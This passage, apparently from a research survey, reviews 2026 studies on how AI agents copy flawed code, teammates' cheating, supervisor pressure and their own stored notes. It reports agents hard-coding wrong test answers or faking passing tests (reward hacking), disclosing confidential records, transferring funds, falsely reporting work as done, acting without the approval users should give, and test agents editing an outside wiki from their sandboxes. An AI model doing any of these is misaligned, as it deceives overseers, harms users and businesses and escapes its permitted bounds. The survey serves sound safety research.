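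A reasonable objection to this reading is that the agents may not have noticed the flaw while writing the code. The 69.9% shows what they could find when prompted, and asking whether code contains bugs hints that it might. Checking finished work is also a different task from writing it, and people catch mistakes in proofreading that they missed while typing. The agents' explanations need even more caution, since a model can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on what it did. Here, though, the experiment independently supports the explanations, because changing the surrounding code changed the result.

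Agents seldom raised the problem themselves. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in its final message in 11.8% of its vulnerable runs and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did. A developer who reads only the agent's summary would usually not learn of the flaw, although one short question would expose it about 70% of the time. Similarly, an agent in the shop that would criticize the release script in a review might still copy it when someone asks for a release.

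### Code that agents read and do not use

Programmers generally expect one another to reuse an existing function instead of writing a second version, because somebody then has to fix every bug twice. If agents were good at adopting a project's norms, they should follow this one, but they often write duplicates.

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 617 pull requests (proposed changes) to crewAI, an open-source project. For each one, they compared every new function with every existing function and recorded the highest similarity, using a model that represents what code does as well as how it looks. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. The study covers one repository and uses an indirect measure, so the nearly two-to-one ratio may not hold elsewhere.

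The study also scored the emotional tone of review comments on a larger set of 3,858 pull requests. Reviewers showed less anger and disgust toward agents' work than toward people's. They may have missed the duplication or not minded it. Either way, an agent trying to learn from reviews what the team disapproves of would find little about writing the same function twice.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* They gave agents 75 sequences of five tasks, each in a real Python library. Every task began in a fresh session, but the agent's earlier code stayed in the repository. From the second task onward, the instructions listed the functions the agent had already written and encouraged it to reuse them. The researchers used a reference solution to determine which functions were worth reusing.

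Agents called 83.9% of the relevant functions they had written themselves in the second task and 69.1% in the fifth. Every agent opened at least 98.9% of these functions during the study, so the decline wasn't due to a failure to find them. Agents also read less of the library's original code, falling from 83.6% of the relevant functions in the first task to 35.4% in the fifth. By the end, 50.8% of the sequences contained at least one function whose logic the agent had rewritten when it could have called the original. That share could only rise, because a sequence counted from its first duplicate onward. Pass rates barely changed, so the duplication would not have been apparent from them.

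Ma and colleagues also varied what one agent's instructions said about earlier work. The agent reused 30.0% of its own relevant functions when given no information about them, 67.8% when given a list of their names and descriptions, and 29.2% when given their complete source code. With the source code, 94.7% of its sequences contained a rewritten function by the fifth task. The list came with encouragement to reuse and the source code did not, which may explain part of the difference. A drawback of the list was that the agent opened about half as many files and reused less of the library's original code.

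These findings conflict with the copying experiments less than they seem to. An agent that reads a function and writes its own version has still copied from it, but it has imitated the function where a programmer would have called it. That would explain why seeing the full source did not help. Agents may also pick up norms that are visible in a single file, such as how to name a field, more easily than norms about how files should relate to one another.

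The first premise of the argument about drift, that agents copy local practice, is therefore true of only some practices. Agents reliably copy a nearby pattern that fits the task, but they are much less likely to follow a project's broader standards, even ones that people in the project would consider more important.

### The codebase as memory

Agents can copy code that earlier agents copied, so a codebase acts as a memory even for agents that have none of their own. Suppose a shop's release script leaves out the payment test, and an agent copies the script for a new service. The next agent finds two scripts without the test, and if it copies one for a third service, there will be three.

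This kind of memory is harder to clear than a notes file, and unlike Copilot's memories, it does not expire when it goes unused. Replacing the model probably wouldn't help much, since every agent that Zhu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested copied from existing code, regardless of which company made the agent. Sun and colleagues point out that a careless developer, a weaker model or an attacker could write the first example, which the best agents then reproduce.

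They warn that this cycle could steadily reduce the security of codebases, but they inferred this from single-step experiments, in which an agent wrote one piece of code and the run ended. Zhu and colleagues also started every run from a fresh copy of the repository. Neither team observed an agent copying something that an earlier agent had copied.

A pattern would spread if agents used it in new files more often than it appears in existing ones. Zhu and colleagues published counts that allow a rough estimate. For the five of their six choices where the alternative was not the agents' default, agents adopted it in about 16% of runs when one task file in three used it, 44% when two did, and 96% when all three did. The first two rates are well below the alternative's existing share, so each new file would tend to make it rarer. The third would nearly preserve it.

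For the sixth choice, the alternative *was* the agents' default. They adopted it in 45% of runs when one file in three used it and in 72% when two in three did. Both rates are higher than the share of files already using it, so the pattern would tend to spread.

On these numbers, the practice in a single odd file would usually disappear, a unanimous practice would mostly persist, and a mixed codebase would move toward whatever the models already preferred. In the mixed case, the code would drift toward the models' training, gradually erasing a local norm. The estimate is crude because it averages over very different agents and choices, depends on which files held the examples, and comes from runs where the prompt asked agents to follow conventions. Still, it is a reason to doubt that one vulnerable function is generally enough to start a cycle, as Sun and colleagues suggest it could be. Their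 own results partly fit this doubt, since the effects in the web applications grew when the number of neighbors rose from one to five.

Studies that run for several steps do find that code gets worse, but they have trouble showing that copying is the cause. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents wrote a program and then extended it over three to eight steps. Each step was a new session in which only the code survived. The researchers measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with too many branches. They gave each function a weight of

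CC × √SLOC,

where CC is the number of independent paths through the function and SLOC is its number of lines. Erosion is the fraction of the total weight in functions where CC exceeds 10.

It rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 repositories used for comparison. Prompts that asked for cleaner code improved the initial code, but it then deteriorated at about the same rate. Agents copying their own bad style would produce this pattern, but so would agents adding features to the same functions without ever tidying them up. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't test agents extending somebody else's clean program. The second explanation is favored by the finding that duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful coding patterns rose by only 0.3%. If agents had increasingly copied their own bad style, that density should have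 risen more.

General untidiness may not do much damage to the next task. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made clean and messy versions of six repositories and ran Claude Code on 33 tasks in both. The agent passed the hidden tests equally often. In the clean versions, it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. Trivedi and Schmitt did not measure whether the agent wrote messier code in messy surroundings, which the cycle would require.

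Pan, Zhang and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026). They built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of real Python projects. An agent did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. It completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when it started from its own changes, and 14.0 points fewer if the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

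Nearly all of this came from mistakes that were already present. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code was failing earlier tests before the new task began, and agents almost never repaired it. When their own code passed its tests, agents did about as well as when they started from the developers' code (2.7 points better, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

In one of their cases, an agent copied its own mistake into a later task. The project, python_unidiff, reads files that describe changes to code. The agent had to add a function that accepts such a description as text, and it split the text in a way that lost the line endings. In a new session, it had to make another part of the program accept text. It read its earlier function, copied the faulty method and failed again. When the same agent started the second task from the developers' version instead, it copied their correct method and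 passed.

The agent had no notes from the first session, so the codebase acted as its memory here. The researchers also hid the tests that its first attempt failed. Pan and colleagues recommend running all earlier tests after every change, which would probably have stopped this mistake at the first step. That remedy works less well for the shop, where agents would copy the practice of leaving out a test.

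## What agents copy from colleagues and supervisors

Existing code can show an agent a shortcut, but colleagues can also approve of it or object to it, and a supervisor can order the agent to take it. In experiments from the second half of 2026, most models copied a teammate's cheating, and agents grew more careless under a careless supervisor. There is far less evidence that they kept these habits in their next job.

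### One teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Before each experiment began, Vaid preregistered its design, analyses and predictions.

Each agent received a programming problem whose test file contained one wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to alter the tests or to write code that recognizes particular test inputs. If they could not finish the task within those rules, they were to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed, or report the fault. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong answer for that input.

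In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The system automatically labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted successful cheats and rejected correct programs. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

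In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a follow-up where agents had no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence in their instructions, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate almost as much as three did. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 44% of the time with no accepted cheats in the record, 96% with one, and 100% with three. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 9%, 86%, and 94%.

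### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat gives an agent both a sign that the team tolerates cheating and a method that works. Vaid found support for both as explanations for copying. Four conditions from three of the experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna, allow a rough comparison of the two.

| What the agent had | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No example and no statement about acceptance | 6% |
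| The statement that passing code is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no statement | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat labeled accepted, with the statement | 96% |

On these figures, a working example added more than 50 points whether or not the agent had been told how acceptance worked. Approval added 30 to 40 points, so the method seems to matter more.

The social influence of seeing that a colleague was willing to cheat seems to explain only a small part of the example's effect. When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

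Social psychologists distinguish following others because they may know the answer (informational conformity) from following them to fit in (normative conformity). *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out that the two produce the same behavior through different mechanisms. Vaid's agents had a practical reason to copy, since honest work kept failing. Seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, even though these agents had not been shown an example of cheating.

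Vaid also used a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, to look for signs that a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, treated cheating as permitted. The probe's scale ran from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told outright that it could cheat. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the model treated the label itself as permission.

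Some agents may have cheated because they trusted the test. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, though only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent could cheat because it held a mistaken belief, followed a tolerated convention or had a handy method, without caring less about honest work than it did before.

### Rejections and warnings

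Rejecting a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it if it stays in the record. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, and cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

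Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but their effect depended on when and where they appeared. When the record contained an unlabeled cheat, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. An endorsement from the cheater made no difference. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabeled. A note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

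A second objector made cheating much rarer. In teams with one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In the shop that skips its payment test, two developers objecting in the team chat before the release might deter an agent from skipping it, but a comment in the release log probably wouldn't.

### Copies of copies

The studies of existing code stopped after one step, so they couldn't show whether a bad pattern outlives its source. Vaid tested this with 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work.

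Among the remaining agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The planted cheater had only six neighbors, so most of the agents who cheated cannot have copied it directly. Warnings from the honest agents kept cheating down to 12%. But all this happened on only one of Vaid's two programming problems, and on the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

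In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained a model until it regularly hacked its tests, then gave programs it had written for other tasks to an ordinary agent as references. The next agent received the ordinary agent's passing programs, and so on down a chain, so the hacking model was involved only in the first step.

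Across the full set of tasks, genuine solutions generally reduced the share of hacks. But on tasks that a model solved at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of hack became much more common as the chain went on, and the justifications for it in the code became more persuasive.

A simplified version of their analysis shows why difficulty matters. Suppose each agent sees k example programs, and a small fraction x of them are hacks. The chance of seeing one is then about kx. An agent that sees a hack copies it with probability θ, and an agent that sees none solves the task honestly with probability u and never hacks. So about kxθ of all attempts are passing hacks and about u are honest passes, and the fraction of hacks among the next set of examples is roughly

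x′ = (kθ/u)·x.

Hacks spread if kθ is larger than u. With invented values of k = 5 and θ = 0.1, hacks grow by a quarter at each step if agents honestly solve 40% of tasks (u = 0.4), but shrink by more than a third if they solve 80%. A shortcut should therefore spread most easily where honest work often fails, which is also where a team is most tempted to tolerate it.

### The next problem

Vaid ran two experiments on whether cheating carries over to new work. In one, agents solved a first problem while shown a record that either contained an accepted cheat or was empty. They then solved a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others.

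In the other experiment, the first agent wrote notes and a fresh agent solved the second problem with only those notes. The fresh agent cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if it hadn't.

The first result shows that cheating can transfer to a new problem, but not that the agents' values had changed. The whole first problem was still in their context windows, including the cheat that most of them had probably written themselves, so they may have been repeating their own solution. In the second result, most of the difference disappeared when the conversation was removed and only the notes remained.

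Notes might still carry a little of the habit. With 168 agents in each condition, chance could easily produce a seven-point gap, but a true increase of as much as 17 points would also fit the data. The outcome must also depend on what the first agents wrote down, since a note like "Check the expected values before coding" would presumably lead to different results than "Hard-code the expected value if a test won't pass." Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat does lasting harm once it enters a shared memory or a training set.

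### Which models copy?

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. It evidently understood the problem, so it probably didn't refrain for lack of ability. Permission to cheat and a method for doing so are not enough to make every model cheat, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason.

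Models from the same company can differ widely in how often they copy cheating, however. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked the tests in 85% of its programs after seeing ten programs from the model trained to cheat. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. Most of the open models tested also hardly ever copied the hacks, but Hu and colleagues note that a model may have a low rate because it fails to recognize or implement a hack or because it declines to use one.

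A bad habit probably also spreads more easily when it looks like normal engineering. The 85% was for a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. When the cheat was a command that ended the test run early, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it only 19% of the time. Hu and colleagues point out that the configuration file resembles ordinary test infrastructure, while the command has no apparent connection with the task. Similarly, Vaid found that agents copied cheats written by other agents far more often than cheats written by the experimenters.

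### Pressure from above

A supervisor has authority that a teammate lacks. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested pressure from supervisors on twelve models acting as purchasing assistants. An environmental rule required the models to use certified suppliers for large purchases, though these cost nearly twice as much. When the rule was worded as a command and nothing else interfered, ten models always complied, and the other two complied at least 83% of the time.

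Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models. It fell considerably when a manager asked the assistant to save money, when an employee applied pressure, or when the assistant learned how enforcement had turned out for another agent. Mentioning a small, unlikely fine lowered Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because the model began to treat a violation as an expense rather than as forbidden. The assistants mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so they had rarely overlooked it. Employees could also persuade noncompliant assistants to follow the rule, which looks more like responsiveness to whoever is speaking than settled indifference to the law.

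### When supervisors, colleagues and memory disagree

In a real workplace, an agent may have a careful supervisor, careless colleagues and old notes that favor shortcuts. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) varies all three. Its 210 tasks cover areas such as finance, health support and software. Each includes a legitimate job and an opportunity to do harm, such as sending confidential records to an outsider who asks for them.

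The researchers made the agent's supervisor, colleagues and memory each good, neutral or bad, and tested 16 of the 27 possible combinations on six models. In the good versions, the supervisor insisted on approvals, colleagues warned against shortcuts, and the memory recorded that caution had worked out well. In the bad versions, the supervisor told the agent to act first and justify it later, colleagues recommended shortcuts, and the memory contained resentment, conspiracy stories or precedents for acting without approval. AI judges scored three kinds of harm: unauthorized disclosure, destructive operations, and work that the agent had quietly neglected or falsely reported as finished. The judges agreed with human reviewers in at least 95% of validation cases.

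In one task, the agent had to coordinate the release of documents without exposing internal notes. With good colleagues, Qwen-3.5-Plus sent short status updates and withheld the documents until it had approval. With bad colleagues, it ran a disclosure procedure five times, each time sending protected material outside the company and transferring funds. In its messages, it claimed to be preserving controls.

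Memory alone had a large effect. With neutral supervisors and colleagues, agents disclosed protected information in 3.7% of runs with a good memory, 16.5% with a neutral one and 40.9% with a bad one. All six models disclosed it more often with the bad memory than with the neutral one. Since the tasks and weights were the same, this is strong evidence that stored text can make an agent behave worse. But the researchers planted the good or bad content themselves, so it isn't evidence that workplaces create such memories.

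Among agents with a bad memory, disclosure rose from 40.9% to 45.5% when the researchers added a good supervisor, to 59.6% with good colleagues, and to 55.5% with both. This is strange, because good colleagues alone had reduced disclosure to 2.4%. Missing runs could account for some of the rise. Only 768 of 1,092 possible pairs of runs are available to compare a bad memory alone with a bad memory plus both good influences. The rate rose by 9.5 points in those pairs, but the missing pairs would need to show an average fall of more than 22 points to cancel that rise. Luo et al. argue that human motives such as resentment can't explain the result, and they don't offer another mechanism. Each model did each task only once under each combination of influences, so the result needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

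The effects of bad influences did not simply add up either. When the runs are pooled by number of bad influences, disclosure rose from 16.5% with none to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three. The averages across the six models below show where the simple sum differs from the observed rate. The middle column is the neutral rate plus the increases that each bad influence produced alone.

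| Bad influences | Disclosure if the effects added up | Measured disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | – | 51.7% |
| Colleagues | – | 23.4% |
| Memory | – | 40.9% |
| Supervisor and colleagues | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| Supervisor and memory | 76.1% | 58.9% |
| Colleagues and memory | 47.8% | 60.2% |
| All three | 83.0% | 52.3% |

Bad colleagues had little effect on their own but a considerable effect when the agent also had a bad memory, perhaps because the memory contained precedents for what the colleagues recommended. The effects of a bad supervisor and a bad memory overlapped, since either alone was often enough to cause a disclosure.

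Overlap explains why the rate levels off, but not why it falls. Luo and colleagues suggest "contextual saturation", meaning that once bad cues dominate, another adds little pressure and may introduce redundancy or conflict. Alternatively, three sources urging the same misconduct may look like an attack or a test, which makes the models more cautious. The experiment didn't test either idea. The fall seems real, since each pair of bad influences produced more disclosure than all three together on the same tasks, and five of the six models showed the fall.

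### Teams where nobody checks

An agent can behave worse in a team without copying anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with one project manager and eight programmers using the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and savings.

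Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's record on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will handle another.

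Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Team members ran the complete program on real data less often, so they found fewer dangerous errors. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or pass it on.

The researchers then estimated how much of the sepsis gap these behaviors explained. Across the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Accounting for whether anyone tested the whole program reduced the gap to 18.4 points. Also accounting for whether anyone discovered harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding whether anyone attempted a fix reduced it to 3.9. Together, the three behaviors account for 84% of the gap.

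That figure probably overstates how well the cause is understood. Most of the reduction comes from the last step, and programs were unsurprisingly safer when somebody tried to fix them. The AI that labeled the behaviors also knew each program's final results, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

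Better evidence comes from changing who was responsible. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with authority to edit any part of the program, restored much of the lost safety on the sepsis task. Adding a written safety specification made the improvement more reliable. Code review and group chat did not reliably help. If the agents had come to value savings over patients, appointing a safety lead should not have helped so much. Similarly, an agent that skips the shop's payment test because checking it is someone else's job might run the test if given that job.

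### Agents in the wild

Researchers designed the situations in all of these experiments, but in June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found their own way to share information. The agents had to answer timed questions using public statistics websites. They discovered that they could edit a small German wiki from inside their sandboxes (closed test environments), and used it to leave each other questions and answers. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, but the pages stayed on the wiki.

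*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) compared the text written under 1,201 usernames with what was visible at the time. Newcomers copied choices roughly in proportion to how common those choices were. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten new ones did too. The page an agent was editing influenced its wording most. When that page conflicted with recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time, much as coding agents follow the files nearest to their task.

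For a choice between two forms, A and B, De Marzo and colleagues use the rule

P(A) = m + (1 − m − n)·r.

Here r is the share of form A on the page. The agent's own habits determine m, the chance that it writes A when it sees only B, and n, the chance that it writes B when it sees only A. If each generation of agents saw only the previous generation's text, the share of A would eventually settle at m/(m + n), wherever it started. Each generation would close a fraction m + n of the remaining gap.

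That fraction averaged 0.28 for habits such as capitalization and 0.09 for terms invented on the wiki. At those rates, half the gap would disappear in about two generations for capitalization and in more than seven for an invented term. Local conventions last longest where training gave the model no preference. De Marzo and colleagues warn that in such cases the first writer can set the convention for all later ones.

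We can't tell from the data whether agents read everything visible to them, and similar agents doing similar tasks might choose the same words anyway. De Marzo and colleagues also measured where agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they phrased things, but did not test whether agents copied the willingness to share answers.

In a larger study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found almost no social influence. They analyzed 290,251 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, from its launch in January to February 8, 2026. To measure how similar the posts were, they converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

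Agents' later posts on Moltbook were as likely to move away from the network's average as toward it, whereas socialization should have brought them closer. Agents shifted toward the kinds of posts that had earned them the most votes no more than they did when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Their posts also didn't become more like a post they had commented on. Li and colleagues conclude that a large population and frequent contact are not enough to produce socialization.

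The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The wiki study compared an agent's words with the page it was editing. The Moltbook study compared up to 20 posts an agent wrote before making a comment with up to 20 it wrote afterward. By the time it wrote the later posts, the text it had commented on may have left its context window. Influence on the wiki also faded quickly. The last 30 usernames predicted a newcomer's name over four times as strongly as the 30 before them.

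Moltbook is a poor model of a workplace. The data cover less than two weeks, and the agents had no common task. A change in how carefully an agent works might not alter the topics or wording of its posts. The study is good evidence against the idea that agents absorb the norms of any group they talk to, but it provides little evidence about an agent that spends months on one team's code and loads that team's notes every morning.

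## What stored memory adds

Vaid found that notes alone carried little of a cheating habit to a fresh agent. In *Workerville*, bad memories did a lot of damage, but the researchers had written them. The flaky payment test falls between the two, because the agent writes its own notes during ordinary work. In some recent experiments that come close to this case, an agent's notes changed its behavior after a few sessions, sometimes after one, including on tasks that had little to do with the original job.

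### Caution lost while fixing bugs

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the early evidence, from models that newer ones have since replaced. A coding agent worked through a standard set of real software bugs for three rounds, distilling its attempts into general strategies. The researchers then asked it to write malicious programs. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies in its context window, but only 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it wrote the malicious program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor delivered the program.

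The model's weights never changed, and the strategies came from repairing ordinary software. The strategies may have led the agent to treat every request as a technical problem. But Shao and colleagues compared them with an empty memory, not with irrelevant text of the same length, so the extra text itself could have caused some of the drop.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of past actions and customer ratings in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models as memories. In one history, a medical agent had earned good ratings for soothing replies. When a patient then reported a gunshot wound, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases with the histories and in none without them.

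Shao and colleagues also followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten questions after every tenth round. Its answers stayed about as safe as they were at the start until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that a few rounds earlier the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The exact round means little because there was only one run and each test had ten questions, but the sudden drop is more informative because it followed a single event.

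When the researchers told agents to use memories only for reference and to decide independently, refusals of malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and harmful choices in the 40 histories fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. In both cases, the instruction reversed a little over a quarter of the deterioration.

### Do bad memories build up?

The refund case suggests that one entry can be enough. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how memory goes wrong over time. It pairs each of 108 questions, on subjects such as health, finance and food safety, with a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries. A misleading entry might recommend a headache remedy without saying who should avoid it. The agent answered three related questions in a row, and each answer went into its memory. In one version, a simulated user also praised shortcuts and complained about cautious advice.

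Six models, including GPT-4o, gave risky answers to 77–89% of the questions in the first round, before their own answers could affect anything. By the third round, the range was 77–92% without the biased user, and the biased user added 2 to 9 percentage points. So most of the effect came immediately from the planted entries, and the agents' own additions increased it only slightly. The rates are high partly because answers that merely failed to warn about the danger counted as risky.

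Build-up seemed to matter more in a second set of 83 tasks, where agents used tools and their memories contained flawed procedures. Failures rose by 5 to 12 points over three rounds even without the biased user. However, each round used a different problem, and the later problems may have been harder.

Xie and colleagues also gave agents safety guidelines and a tool for correcting their memories. This reduced Qwen3-235B's first-round failures from 76.9% to 20.4% in the question-answering tasks, but only from 77.1% to 69.5% in the tasks with tools. Agents may find it easier to recognize a false statement about medicine than a flawed procedure that has always seemed to work, such as skipping a flaky test.

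### How a permission becomes a rule

Researchers supplied the bad memories in all of these experiments except the bug-fixing one and the refund simulation. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) instead let agents write their own notes during harmless work.

The researchers had agents do 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The researchers then loaded that note into a new session with a much more serious task, where something the agent could see gave it a reason to ask the user before acting. In one task, the agent had to apply a batch of reviewed disability decisions. One row wrongly marked a blind man's status as unconfirmed, because the office had sent its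 request for evidence in a format he couldn't read. A model rated the stakes from one to ten, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9.

The table gives the share of runs in which agents went ahead without asking on the 100 serious tasks from everyday life. All the notes came from coding chores. Agents in the transcript column received the full record of the chore instead of their note.

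| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish two errors that could produce these results. The agent can write a note broader than what the user said, or it can apply a note more broadly than its wording allows. Let sc(H) be the set of situations in which the original session, H, justifies acting without asking, and let sc(m) be the set that the note, m, covers. In the first error, sc(m) contains situations outside sc(H). In the second, the agent acts on the note in a situation outside both sc(H) and sc(m).

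Their minimal example has one setting, c0, where acting directly is right, and other settings where it does harm. A faithful note stores the pair (act, c0), while a note that keeps only the gist stores (act, ·), without the setting. An agent that follows the faithful note exactly never does harm. An agent that follows the gist does harm at a rate of P(x ≠ c0), the probability that a later task comes from another setting. The remembered action was correct in c0, so the harm comes from losing the setting. If a tenth of later tasks came from c0, the rate of harm would be 90%.

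In 93% of 599 notes, the agents made the first error, recording a broader permission than the user had given. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The prompt probably encouraged this by asking for a note about the user that would help in future sessions. A prompt asking for a record of the day's work might have led to narrower notes.

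But narrower notes would not have solved the problem, because the agents made the second error too. Notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 phrased only 15% of its notes as standing rules, yet it also acted unsafely more often when it had its notes. The transcripts kept every detail of the original chore, but they still had a sizable effect on most models and did as much harm as the notes with Opus 4.8.

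Even without stored memory, an agent can wrongly apply an earlier decision to a new case. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* that, within a single session, a small model that had correctly deleted a file after its legal hold was lifted became more likely to delete another file still under hold. With stored memory, an agent can make the same mistake in work that starts weeks later.

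### Memories that permit nothing

A memory can have this effect without containing a permission. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stories about a user's private life and then a professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels. The agent has to merge a large product catalog into a live system, and its tool offers a "quick" or a "comprehensive" check of the data. The user's reading habits are irrelevant to this choice, but they made the agent more likely to choose the quick check.

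The benchmark, MEMDRIFT, has 105 such scenarios covering five traits, including impatience, thrift and comfort with risk, in seven professions. For each scenario, Dabas and colleagues listed the settings that mattered to the task and counted how many changed for the worse compared with an agent that had no memory. Across eight models, the average share that worsened ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with memories that expressed the trait, and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories of the same length and detail. The difference therefore came from the content of the memories, not the extra text.

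These rates describe a worst case, because the researchers had a language model rewrite each scenario up to four times to make the effect as large as possible. Some memories also shared words with the tool's options. When the researchers reassigned the memories to other scenarios so that no words matched, the effect fell to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. So the shared words explain some of the drift, and more than half of it for GPT-5.4.

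The effect persisted in three widely used memory systems that automatically select what to store. These systems often dropped the personal context and saved the preference as a general directive, which is the first of the two errors that Liang and colleagues describe. The agent then has no record that the remark was about novels. But the effect also appeared in the main experiment, where every memory stated its context in full.

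### From stale tests to broken safeguards

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely matches the flaky payment test. An agent found a failing test in a small project. The code was correct and locked against editing, and the project's history showed that its developers had changed the code's behavior on purpose. The test still expected the old behavior, so the right repair was to update it. Each agent did ten jobs like this and kept a note as it worked, typically writing that the code was frozen and that a test that conflicted with it should be changed.

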